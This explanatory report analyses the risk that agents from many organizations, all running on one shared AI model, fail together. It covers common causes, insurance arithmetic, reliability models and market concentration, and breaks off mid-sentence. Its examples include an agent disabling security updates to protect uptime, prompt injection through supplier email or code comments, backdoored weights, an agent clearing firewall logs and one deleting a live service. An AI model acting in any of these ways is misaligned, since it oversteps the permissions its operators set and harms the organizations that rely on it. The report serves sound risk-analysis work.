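# Correlated privileged access when one AI model serves many organizations

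## What does it mean for one model to hold access in many organizations?

Correlated privileged access occurs when many unrelated organizations each give an AI agent permission to act on their systems, and the agents all run on the same model. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Each organization decides how much to permit, and may permit very little. But a fault in the shared model could affect all of them at once, a risk that no single organization chose.

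Three hypothetical organizations are customers of one AI company. A hospital has an AI agent that reads supplier contracts, answers suppliers' email and approves invoices below a fixed sum. A bank's agent installs security patches on staff laptops. A software firm's agent reviews proposed code changes and merges the ones that pass. The purchasing and patching agents resemble scenarios in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

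All three agents run on the same model version. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input, and a version is one fixed set of weights. Successive versions from one developer, which share training methods and often data, form a model family. When an agent starts a task, the provider's servers run an instance, which is a copy of the version that handles only that task or conversation. The hospital's instance and the bank's instance have identical weights, but neither has access to the other's work. Customers here use the model over a network, which makes it an API-served model, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

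A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. When an invoice reaches the hospital, the scaffold sends the model the hospital's standing instructions, the invoice and a list of available tools. The model may return a request to look up a contract, in which case the scaffold does the lookup, adds the result and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an approval or a refusal. A deployment is the whole arrangement, including the hospital's own instructions, tools, data and permissions.

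To approve a payment, the scaffold needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. In a careful design the model never sees the credential, so strictly speaking it holds no access anywhere. "One model holds access in many organizations" is shorthand for saying that the same weights determine what happens with each credential at the hospital, the bank and the software firm.

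Some of this access is privileged, meaning it lets an agent do things ordinary users cannot, such as change settings, accounts or production systems. The bank's agent, for example, has to write to the file system of every laptop. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes as restricting users, and processes that act for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The hospital's purchasing agent therefore gets no access to patient records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

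Access that looks routine can become a foothold, meaning working access from which someone can take further actions. In one scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In another, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's authority over contracts and payments, while the audit logs show a trusted agent at work.

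Least privilege limits how much an organization can lose when one deployment fails, but it doesn't affect how many deployments fail on the same day. The hospital, the bank and the software firm have no way to see that number.

### The argument

The case for treating this as a risk in its own right has five premises:

1. Many organizations use the same model.
2. The agents they run on it hold consequential access.
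3. A common cause, a single fact or event, can make many of these deployments fail together.
4. Differences between the deployments do not stop it.
5. The result is worse than the same number of separate failures.

Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. Three organizations that share a component do not necessarily share its failures. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that even one agent can act differently on identical prompts, because of randomness in the model, other text in its context or changes in its surroundings. The fourth premise also requires a common cause to get past enough safeguards, in enough places, to matter. The bank may want a human to confirm each batch of patches, the hospital's invoice limit caps any single loss, and the software firm runs automatic tests before a merge takes effect. The conclusion is a matter of degree because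 "many", "consequential" and "enough" are all matters of degree.

The fifth premise is that the three failures do more harm if they happen together. If they happen in different months, each victim can call on outside specialists and on neighbors whose systems still work, but if they happen on the same morning, the victims compete for that help. Some failures would also contribute to others, for instance if the bank runs the software firm's product.

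*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point in terms of investment portfolios. When each agent runs its own model, a fault stays local and averages out as the number of agents grows, but when all of them share one model, a fault in it reaches every agent at once, and adding more agents does not reduce its effect. The reasoning is sound if a shared fault does spread this way, but that is the fourth premise, which the paper assumes without testing. The paper describes its figures as illustrative and not calibrated to any real deployment.

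### Three common causes

The common causes at issue differ in who has to do something before anything goes wrong.

Deployments of one model can share a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. If a tendency like that comes from the model's weights, every deployment has it from the first day, though it may not show until something triggers it. Pervasive misalignment, meaning unwanted aims or conduct across most situations, would appear at a hospital, a bank and a software firm alike, and testers would have a fair chance of seeing it before deployment. Context-dependent misalignment appears only with particular inputs or circumstances, which might arise every week at the bank but never at the hospital.

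A shared flaw causes no harm until an outsider exploits it. The standard case is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. If one wording works on the model, it may work on many of its deployments, but the attacker still has to deliver it to each. At the hospital, an email from a supplier would be enough. At the software firm, it could be a comment in a proposed code change. The bank's patching agent reads hardly anything that strangers write, so the attacker may have no way to reach it.

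Someone who compromises a model at its source does not have to deliver an attack to each organization separately. They could alter the training data, the weights, or the update channel through which the supplier sends changes to its customers. They might, for example, add a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a specific trigger switches on. All three organizations would then receive the altered model in the ordinary way, without having made any mistake.

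*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which sets out how insurance for AI agents might work, classifies these risks differently. It uses "correlation" only for cases where a shared outside trigger raises losses across independent deployments. It calls a provider's own flaw a "single point of failure" and harm from agents interacting with each other "systemic". In the terms used here, a provider's flaw and an outside trigger are both common causes. The paper also notes, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, that a new model release can change the risk everywhere without any flaw, because agents gain new capabilities. This fits none of the three causes above. It matters for the second premise because a credential that was harmless with last year's model may be consequential with this year's, even if no customer has changed a setting.

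A provider's outage also affects every customer at once, but it stops the agents from using their access rather than causing them to use it harmfully.

### Correlation and coordination

Correlation is the degree to which failure in one deployment makes failure in another more likely. Instances coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another to reach a joint result. Suppose a badly worded vendor notice leads the hospital's agent and the bank's agent to switch off a security tool on the same afternoon. Their failures are correlated but not coordinated, because neither agent took the other into account. The bank's agent would be coordinating with the software firm's agent if it waited to switch off the tool until the firm's agent had merged a tampered component that the bank was about to install.

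*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that agents deployed by different firms, trained on overlapping data and similar models, may converge on similar strategies without collaborating. Humans can also act alike without agreeing to, as depositors do in a bank run, so the paper's claim that correlated human behavior is always intentional is too strong.

Evidence for correlation is not evidence for coordination, and the two require different defenses. Cutting the channels between agents would hinder a joint plan but would not change a tendency that each instance already has. Some accounts of AI catastrophe lie between the two, such as the researcher Paul Christiano's picture of many automated systems failing at about the same time. Agents can also infect one another through the messages they exchange, but a common cause can affect deployments that have never communicated.

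### Where the idea comes from

A monoculture in farming is a field planted with one crop, which a single pathogen can wipe out. Computer security borrowed the term, most famously in a 2003 debate over the dominance of a single operating system, to describe a population of users who all depend on the same system or very similar ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended the concern to algorithms that screen job and loan applicants, and asked whether a monoculture does harm even when nothing goes wrong.

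In their model two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates privately or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for everyone who uses it. Suppose for a moment that the two kinds of ranking are equally accurate. The firm that hires second then does better with a ranking of its own, and its expected gain over using the shared list is

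E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where π is its own ranking, σ is its rival's, the subscripts mark first and second place, and the last factor is 1 when the rankings have different candidates on top and 0 otherwise. If both rankings have the same favorite, that person is gone and the firm takes its second choice, no worse off on average than with the shared list. If they differ, it gets its own favorite, who under the paper's assumptions is worth more on average than a second choice.

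As the shared ranking becomes more accurate, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm eventually does equally well with either ranking. Just beyond that point, the algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it, even though both would be better off if neither had. They end up worse off because of the paper's other assumption, that a rival with a more accurate ranking leaves a poorer pool for whoever hires second.

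The incentive in the paper's hiring model carries over to AI agents. The hospital, the bank and the software firm can each be right to pick the best AI model on the market, and none of them bears the group's loss of independence. The harm is different, because the hiring model has no attacker, and the paper takes correlated failure under a shock as its starting point without proving it.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which finds it "less problematic than its critics have supposed" and is not convinced by a quick analogy with agriculture. One of its main arguments is that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This argument doesn't apply to access to computer systems, because the number of organizations an attacker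 can breach isn't fixed. The paper also argues that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in many interacting ones. Similarly, a provider that finds a fault in a shared model can fix it for every customer.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies the idea to agents. Under the heading "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures", it argues that training a leading model is so expensive that few organizations can do it, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. Those agents would then share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. Overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training new models on the output of existing ones. The report acknowledges in a footnote that newer developers, including DeepSeek, had recently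 produced strong models more cheaply. The argument is based on how the industry works, and the passage reports no case or experiment in which unrelated deployments failed together.

A few months later, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) called the same weakness among agents inside one organization "monoculture collapse". The weakness is easier to manage there because a single owner controls how every agent is set up, while nobody has that control across the hospital, the bank and the software firm.

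The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the broadest assessment of whether any of this has happened. It warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. It says that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, "may also exhibit correlated failures", but that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Evidence may have been limited in February 2026 because differences between deployments absorb most shared faults, or because too few agents had held serious access for long enough for a shared failure to show. The survey that the report used to chart agents in use dated from December 2024 and covered 67 of them.

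## How much does correlation change the size of the worst case?

Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures a year, but it can make the number in the worst year hundreds of times higher. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 organizations each have a 0.1% chance each year of a serious failure by their AI agent. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a year, however the failures cluster.

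If failures are independent, one organization's failure doesn't make another's more likely. About nine years in ten would then have between 5 and 15 failures, and a year with 22 or more would occur less than once in a thousand years.

In a partial-shock world, agents fail only during a common-cause event, which reliability engineers call a shock. Each year has a 1% chance of a shock, and a shock gives each agent a 10% chance of failing. Each organization's yearly risk is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But on average, 99 years in 100 pass without any failure, and in the remaining year agents at about 1,000 organizations fail at once.

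In a total-shock world, the yearly chance of a shock is only 0.1%, but it hits all 10,000.

An organization that looks only at its own odds has no reason to care which of these worlds it is in, but an insurer that covers all 10,000 does. If the insurer keeps enough money for 25 claims a year, it runs short less than once in 50,000 years in the independent world. In the partial-shock world, it runs short about once a century, and then it owes forty times what it has.

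### From pairs of failures to the total

The pairwise correlation r compares how often two organizations fail in the same year with how often they would do so by chance. If each fails with probability p, then

r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The correlation r is 0 if the two agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the partial-shock world, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 if their failures were independent, so r is about 0.1. If the hospital's agent has failed this year, the chance that the bank's agent has failed too is 10% instead of 0.1%.

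The variance of the total adds up a contribution of p(1 − p) from each of the N organizations and a further r·p(1 − p) from each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Variance = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this, measures how far a year typically strays from the average.

The same formula gives an effective number of independent deployments. Among n independent deployments, the share that fails has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Among N correlated ones the variance is p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

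n = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

| World | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation | Failures in a shock year | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3.2 | no shocks | 0 | 10,000 |
| Partial-shock | 10 | 99.5 | about 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total-shock | 10 | 316 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation r of 0.1, risk across 10,000 deployments averages out only about as well as it would across ten independent ones. Adding customers doesn't help, because the effective number of independent deployments, n, approaches 1/r as the total number, N, grows. A million organizations with the same r would still count as about ten.

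Much smaller correlations matter too. With an r of 0.001, one organization's failure raises another's chance of failing from 0.1% to 0.2%, a change too small to notice when comparing two organizations. Yet the standard deviation of the number of failures across 10,000 organizations more than triples, to 10.5, because the formula multiplies r by N − 1.

Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, showed the same loss of averaging in a small experiment. They trained up to 15 simple classifiers on 100 examples each and let them vote. When the classifiers shared no examples, each added classifier improved the group's accuracy. When they shared 80% of their examples, adding more classifiers helped much less, and when they shared all of them, the group did no better than one classifier. These were not language models, and organizations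 do not vote on each other's decisions, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but does not give a value of r for agents.

### Why r does not settle the worst case

Two worlds can have the same p, r and standard deviation but very different worst cases. Suppose each agent has a 0.09% chance of failing independently each year, and there is also a 0.01% yearly chance of a shock that makes every agent fail. The expected number of failures is 9 + 1 = 10, r is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 100, all as in the partial-shock world. But the worst case is 10,000 failures, compared with 1,000 in the partial-shock world. An ordinary year has about nine failures instead of none, so the record would look like that of the independent world until the shock came.

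Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that average pairwise correlation does not determine how often every member of a group fails together. Chen also found that language models all failed the same mathematics problems about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted.

Reliability engineers have dealt with this for decades, because a nuclear plant with four backup pumps is no safer than one with a single pump if the same fault stops all four. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced. It splits each component's failure rate into two parts:

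λ = λ_independent + λ_common, with β = λ_common / λ

In the beta-factor model, every common-cause event disables the whole group. The world with nine ordinary failures a year fits this model with β = 10%. The partial-shock world fits the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock disables each component with some fixed probability.

The choice between such models matters more as the group grows. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares six common-cause models in systems of 30 components, with the dependence between any two components the same in every model. With β at 5%, the average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from 1.05 to 1.91, depending on the model. With β at 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

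Generic values of β run from about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and are higher where components share an environment, a design or maintenance staff. Applying one of these values to AI agents would be a guess, because copies of a model share their weights completely, while the hospital, the bank and the software firm have different environments and staff. Lagos and Ávila also treat all components as interchangeable, but these three organizations differ from one another.

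The alpha-factor model does not assume how many components a shock will affect. It uses a separate parameter, α_j, for the fraction of failure events that involve exactly j components, so it needs data on events of every size. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about the alphas. This is true even in a mature industry with standardized parts.

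Where such data are missing, engineers rely on judgment. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, describes methods that estimate β from the qualities of a design, with weights that reliability engineers assign. Its account of common-cause failure, which applies well to AI, requires both a failure cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. A flaw in the model's weights is a failure cause, and the shared model couples the deployments. If the flaw shows only when an agent reads a certain kind of text, the failure also depends on how many deployments receive such text.

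### What insurers assume

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean the risk that one event leads to claims on many policies. They can cover house fires cheaply because fires in different towns are nearly independent, which makes total claims predictable even though individual fires are not.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) first models how many incidents each firm has and how much each costs, then adds dependence between firms to capture accumulation, where many firms suffer losses together. Dependence matters most for the capital an insurer must hold, because capital rules concern the extreme tail of losses. The paper's journal version calls risks that are independent across policyholders "idiosyncratic" and notes that classical actuarial methods suit large pools of them.

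Cyber risks differ in how strongly they are correlated. Bohme and Kataria (2006) made this point in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, when worms and viruses were the usual reason for calling cyber risk uninsurable. The same is true of failures by AI agents. An agent's misreading of one odd contract is nearly independent of other failures, while an attack that works on every copy of a model can cause highly correlated ones. Using a single correlation r for "AI failure" would hide this difference.

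The formulas above also assume that every failure causes the same loss, but cyber losses vary in size. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites a finding that the chance of an incident exposing more than n people's identities falls roughly as n^(−0.7). A distribution with a tail exponent below 1 has no finite mean, so the average loss doesn't converge as an insurer adds more incidents, even independent ones. The number of people limits the size of real breaches, but a pool would have to be enormous before that limit made the average loss stable.

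The most direct treatment of shared AI models is *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which checks 55 AI-related threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' clients when a model provider fails. It argues that such a failure breaks two conditions of insurability, because the losses are not independent and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would exceed what customers would pay. Hurricane losses are also correlated, but a hurricane is an external event whose damage scales with wind speed, while a fault in a model has no such scale.

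The argument is right about the premium if the worst case is as large as the paper supposes. But the paper effectively assumes a total shock when it says that every client using the failed model faces a claim at the same moment "by construction". One of its own examples, a model update that causes errors on a certain class of prompts, would harm only the clients who send such prompts, and how many do is an empirical question.

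According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks the insurance industry could pay for one $400 million loss, but not for a thousand or ten thousand claims caused by one AI provider's error. Those are also the sizes of the partial and total shocks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

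### Why failing together is worse than failing separately

A thousand failures in one week should count as worse than a thousand spread over a century, though the analysis so far has counted them equally. The clearest reason is that victims share responders. Suppose specialists can restore 50 organizations a week. An organization that fails alone is disrupted for one week, so 1,000 separate failures cause 1,000 organization-weeks of disruption. When 1,000 organizations fail together, the first 50 wait one week and the last 50 wait twenty, for a total of 10,500 organization-weeks.

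With c repairs a week, n simultaneous failures cause roughly n²/(2c) organization-weeks of disruption, so disruption grows with the square of the number of failures. Correlation therefore raises the average as well as the worst case. The expected disruption per year is about 10 organization-weeks in the independent world, 105 in the partial-shock world and 1,005 in the total-shock world, even though all three have ten expected failures.

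The penalty depends on each organization needing its own repair. If the provider can undo the fault for all its customers in a week, nobody queues and the difference disappears. That is plausible for an agent that has begun refusing valid invoices. It is much less plausible if an attacker has used the agents to gain footholds, because fixing the model doesn't remove the intruder, and someone has to search each organization's systems.

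A fallback supplier can fail at the same time as the main one. If the hospital keeps a second purchasing service in reserve, and each service has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a year, both fail in one year in a million. If both run on the same model in the partial-shock world, both fail in one year in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A hospital could pay for the second service for years without learning how little protection it bought. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study in which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen advise organizations to trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can actually switch.

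Victims also depend on one another. A bank can work around one failed software supplier, but perhaps not around a failed supplier, payment processor and telephone company in the same week. Financial ties can spread the damage further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage but erases several trillion dollars of GDP, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Its precedent is the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001, which froze construction and grounded aircraft. The paper assigns no probability to this worst-case scenario.

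### The missing numbers

Nobody has measured p, the yearly chance that an agent with privileged access causes a serious failure, because no one has a reliable count of the failures or the agents. Nor has anyone measured how often shocks occur, what share of deployments a typical shock would hit, or how many organizations responders could restore at once. Researchers have measured how often different models give the same wrong answers to test questions, but r in these formulas concerns harmful actions in working deployments.

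*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests using the status pages and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish as partial records, but acknowledges that the base rates are sparse. Status pages mostly record outages, so they provide little evidence of how often agents act harmfully. Reinsurance News reports that Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, also calls data on AI losses very limited.

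Waiting for more data will not help much. In the partial-shock world, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in ten years, and it would take about 300 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing one shock, while models change several times a year. Researchers can more easily learn what share of deployments a given fault would reach, by running one model under many instructions, tools and permissions and counting how many deployments fail.

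## How many organizations rely on the same few models, and what access do the agents have?

Tens of thousands of organizations pay the same AI company, more than the 10,000 in the example above. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of US businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, paid Anthropic in October 2026, and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), so roughly 38,000 of them paid Anthropic that month.

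Payment records don't depend on a manager's memory or candor. But any payment counts, so a business with one employee's chat subscription is counted the same as one running a fleet of agents. The median business spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI. About 1% of businesses, which would be fewer than a thousand in a sample of this size, account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian describes these businesses as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many organizations therefore share a supplier, but far fewer use its models heavily.

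Many businesses also pay both companies. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both, or at least half of those that paid for AI. A business with two suppliers may still give all its privileged work to one of them.

### The 88% figure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 88% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, the interfaces through which a company's own software calls a model, according to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The figure is widely repeated. It comes from an annual report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

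The 88% is an estimate of spending inferred from workloads. In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies that already used it. The respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the result with public financial figures. An edition from earlier that year, by Menlo Ventures (2025), put the same three companies at a combined 77%, but it measured usage rather than spending, so some of the rise may come from the change of measure.

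API spending was also only $12.5 billion of the $37 billion that Menlo estimates companies spent on generative AI in 2025, and more than half of the total went to finished applications. The 88% is the combined share of API spending that went to three companies with many models, and the heaviest spenders count most toward it, so it does not mean that 88% of enterprises share a model.

A survey by another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, instead puts OpenAI first, with a majority of spending on models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the survey of executives at 100 large companies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

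| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Estimated share of US enterprise API spending, November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of model spending at 100 large companies, published January 2026 | not given | about 56% | not given | Invests in OpenAI |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of those companies using the supplier's models in production | 44% | 78% | not given | Invests in OpenAI |
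| Kharazian | Share of Ramp's US businesses that paid the supplier, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given | Sells cards and tools for managing AI spending |

Each investor's survey finds that the company the investor backed is ahead. Bias may not be the only reason, because the Andreessen Horowitz survey left out AI coding startups, and Menlo finds Anthropic strongest in coding. Whichever company leads, both surveys and the payment records show that a large part of the market depends on two or three suppliers.

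### From suppliers to model versions

A supplier's customers do not all use the same model version, so its market share is only an upper limit on the share of organizations that run the same weights. Wang and colleagues come closest to counting customers by version. In their survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, and 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Multiplying by the production shares in the table suggests that about 33% of the 100 companies ran one of the two Anthropic models and about 36% one of the two OpenAI models. OpenAI's customers were spread across more versions because many had kept older models that still worked well enough.

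Both companies have released newer models since. In Ramp's data for October 2026, four product lines accounted for 69.5% of spending: Opus and Fable from Anthropic, and Sol and Astra from OpenAI. That is a high concentration, but a line such as Opus includes successive versions, and the figure again gives more weight to the heaviest users because it measures spending.

The first premise therefore holds easily for suppliers and fairly well for model versions, at least among large companies. It doesn't require any company to use only one model, and in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies were using or testing three or more model families.

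### Models inside other products

The AI companies' own statements give only a rough idea of how many organizations they serve. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing lists 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, but it also writes one to sell shares. An earlier, less official count in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* showed more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year by early April 2026, twice as many as in February.

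*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex has more than 5 million weekly users. That figure counts people rather than organizations. One large employer could account for thousands of users, and others may not work for any organization.

Customer lists also omit organizations that get a model through another company. Amazon's cloud division sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026). Google's and Microsoft's clouds also offer it, according to the research firm Sacra, and software developers can build it into their products. A hospital that buys purchasing software could be running Claude without dealing with Anthropic, and perhaps without knowing it.

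Such indirect use is probably common. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI uses ready-made and built the rest. Wang and colleagues found that large companies still get much of their AI through Microsoft and other established software suppliers, and that 65% of the companies prefer these suppliers when they have a choice.

The hidden model isn't always from the leading three. The coding tool Cursor, for example, built its own model on the Chinese open-weight model Qwen, according to Tully and colleagues. Some applications also send different tasks to different models, so a buyer may not be able to tell which one handled a given request. This also weakens the surveys, since managers can't report a dependence that the supplier hasn't disclosed.

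### What agents may do

The evidence is weaker for the second premise, that these agents hold consequential access. Tully and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025, only 16% of enterprise AI deployments and 27% of startup deployments were agents in the strong sense, in which a model plans and carries out actions, observes the results and adapts. Most of the others followed a fixed sequence of steps, or a simple routing rule, around a single call to a model. A fixed sequence can still involve a powerful credential. If the hospital's software pays every invoice that the model marks as valid, a wrong answer can cost the hospital money even though the model does no planning.

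In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The paper examines how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter use) businesses in Ramp's data consumed. If agents ran around the clock without people, Sunday would account for about a seventh of use, or 14%. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions.

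The timing is better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it. An agent that approves invoices as they arrive would be busiest on weekdays even if nobody watched it. Sunday's share can also fall while Sunday use grows, if weekday use grows faster. And an agent that runs only in office hours may still have extensive permissions, such as all the rights of the account of the engineer who started it.

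The leading products can already read and write files and run commands. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, describes Claude Code as "writing, planning, editing, testing, debugging, and committing code" in large working codebases. Committing code records a change in a project's history, often shortly before the change goes live. Claude Code also works through the terminal, according to Sacra, and a terminal can run almost any command the user's account permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks.

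In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so users can move from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. An organization that bought a chat assistant could therefore acquire an agent without separately deciding to deploy one, unless an administrator restricts it. OpenAI says that use of Codex has also spread beyond programmers. About 20% of its users in June 2026 were other office workers, who used it for research, data analysis and automating routine work, sometimes running several tasks at once.

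Spending is a rough guide to where agents do most of their work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. The software firm is therefore a more typical case than the hospital or the bank. The spending data do not show whether support agents need to change customers' accounts or only answer questions.

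The sources don't count how many organizations let agents change live systems, but they do describe one incident. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) retells a Financial Times report about Kiro, an agent from Amazon's cloud division. Kiro reportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again, which it could do without human approval. The outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon was using its own agent, so the access it allowed may not be typical of its customers.

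A product's capabilities limit what its agents can do, but each agent's access depends on the tools and credentials its owner connects and the approvals the owner requires. Actual access differs enough from the product's limit that a count of agents can be very misleading without a list of their permissions.

### The Pentagon's 103,000 agents

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is an unusually large example. In December 2025 Google became the first company to supply an AI tool through GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google provided the tool to more than three million civilian and military staff for unclassified work. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff create an agent by describing it in ordinary language.

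An unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that users had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available. Another official, Glassman, put the number at about 100,000 but the period at two weeks, speaking at a conference covered by DefenseScoop (2026). Both officials described the program as a success, and neither account includes an outside check.

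The 103,000 agents had run 1.1 million sessions in total, or about 11 each, where a session is one person using one agent once. The current rate was 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. Since a popular agent can have thousands, many of the others were probably idle.

All of the agents ran on Google's Gemini, though Breaking Defense does not identify the version. They handle unclassified data that can still be sensitive. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* mentions analysts who turn images containing controlled unclassified information, which is restricted but not secret, into memos, and financial officers who build tools to analyze accounts. The agents are authorized at Impact Level 5, which the official presented as proof of strict controls on handling the department's information. That authorization concerns the data the agents may handle and does not by itself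 determine what actions they may take, including on other systems.

Official descriptions suggest that most of these actions are modest. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* calls the agents "narrow, task-specific assistants", and instructors at the workshop showed how to base one on a single document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. Some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would require, and a human is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. The Department of War also advertises agents that perform multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and can be shared between teams for immediate use. It does not list the agents' permissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any agent can send messages, alter records or change accounts.

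GenAI.mil is a weak example of correlated privileged access, even though it has many agents. The agents share a supplier, and a fault in Gemini could affect many of them at once. But they belong to one organization, which can set rules for all of them or shut them down. Most of the agents that officials describe also work with documents rather than administer systems.

### The missing count

No public count links model versions to the privileged credentials their agents hold, and multiplying the available figures does not produce one. Taking 16% of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers gives about 1,900, but the 16% is a share of deployments, not customers, and comes from a different sample almost a year earlier. Under Menlo's definition, a deployment that only searches documents can also qualify as an agent.

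Different companies hold different parts of the information. A provider can record which version answered a request and which tools the scaffold offered, but it usually can't see what the credential behind each tool permits. If a bank uses the model in an agent, the bank's systems list the credential and its permissions but may not record that a model decides how to use it. If the bank bought the agent from a software company that gets the model through a cloud platform, the records are spread over four companies. To count the organizations that have given one version privileged access, someone would have to match those records across all the companies.

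## Do copies of one model behave alike in different organizations?

Copies of one model behave alike when they read the same text, but copies in different organizations seldom do. A language model is a function that can be written as

P(next token | context; weights)

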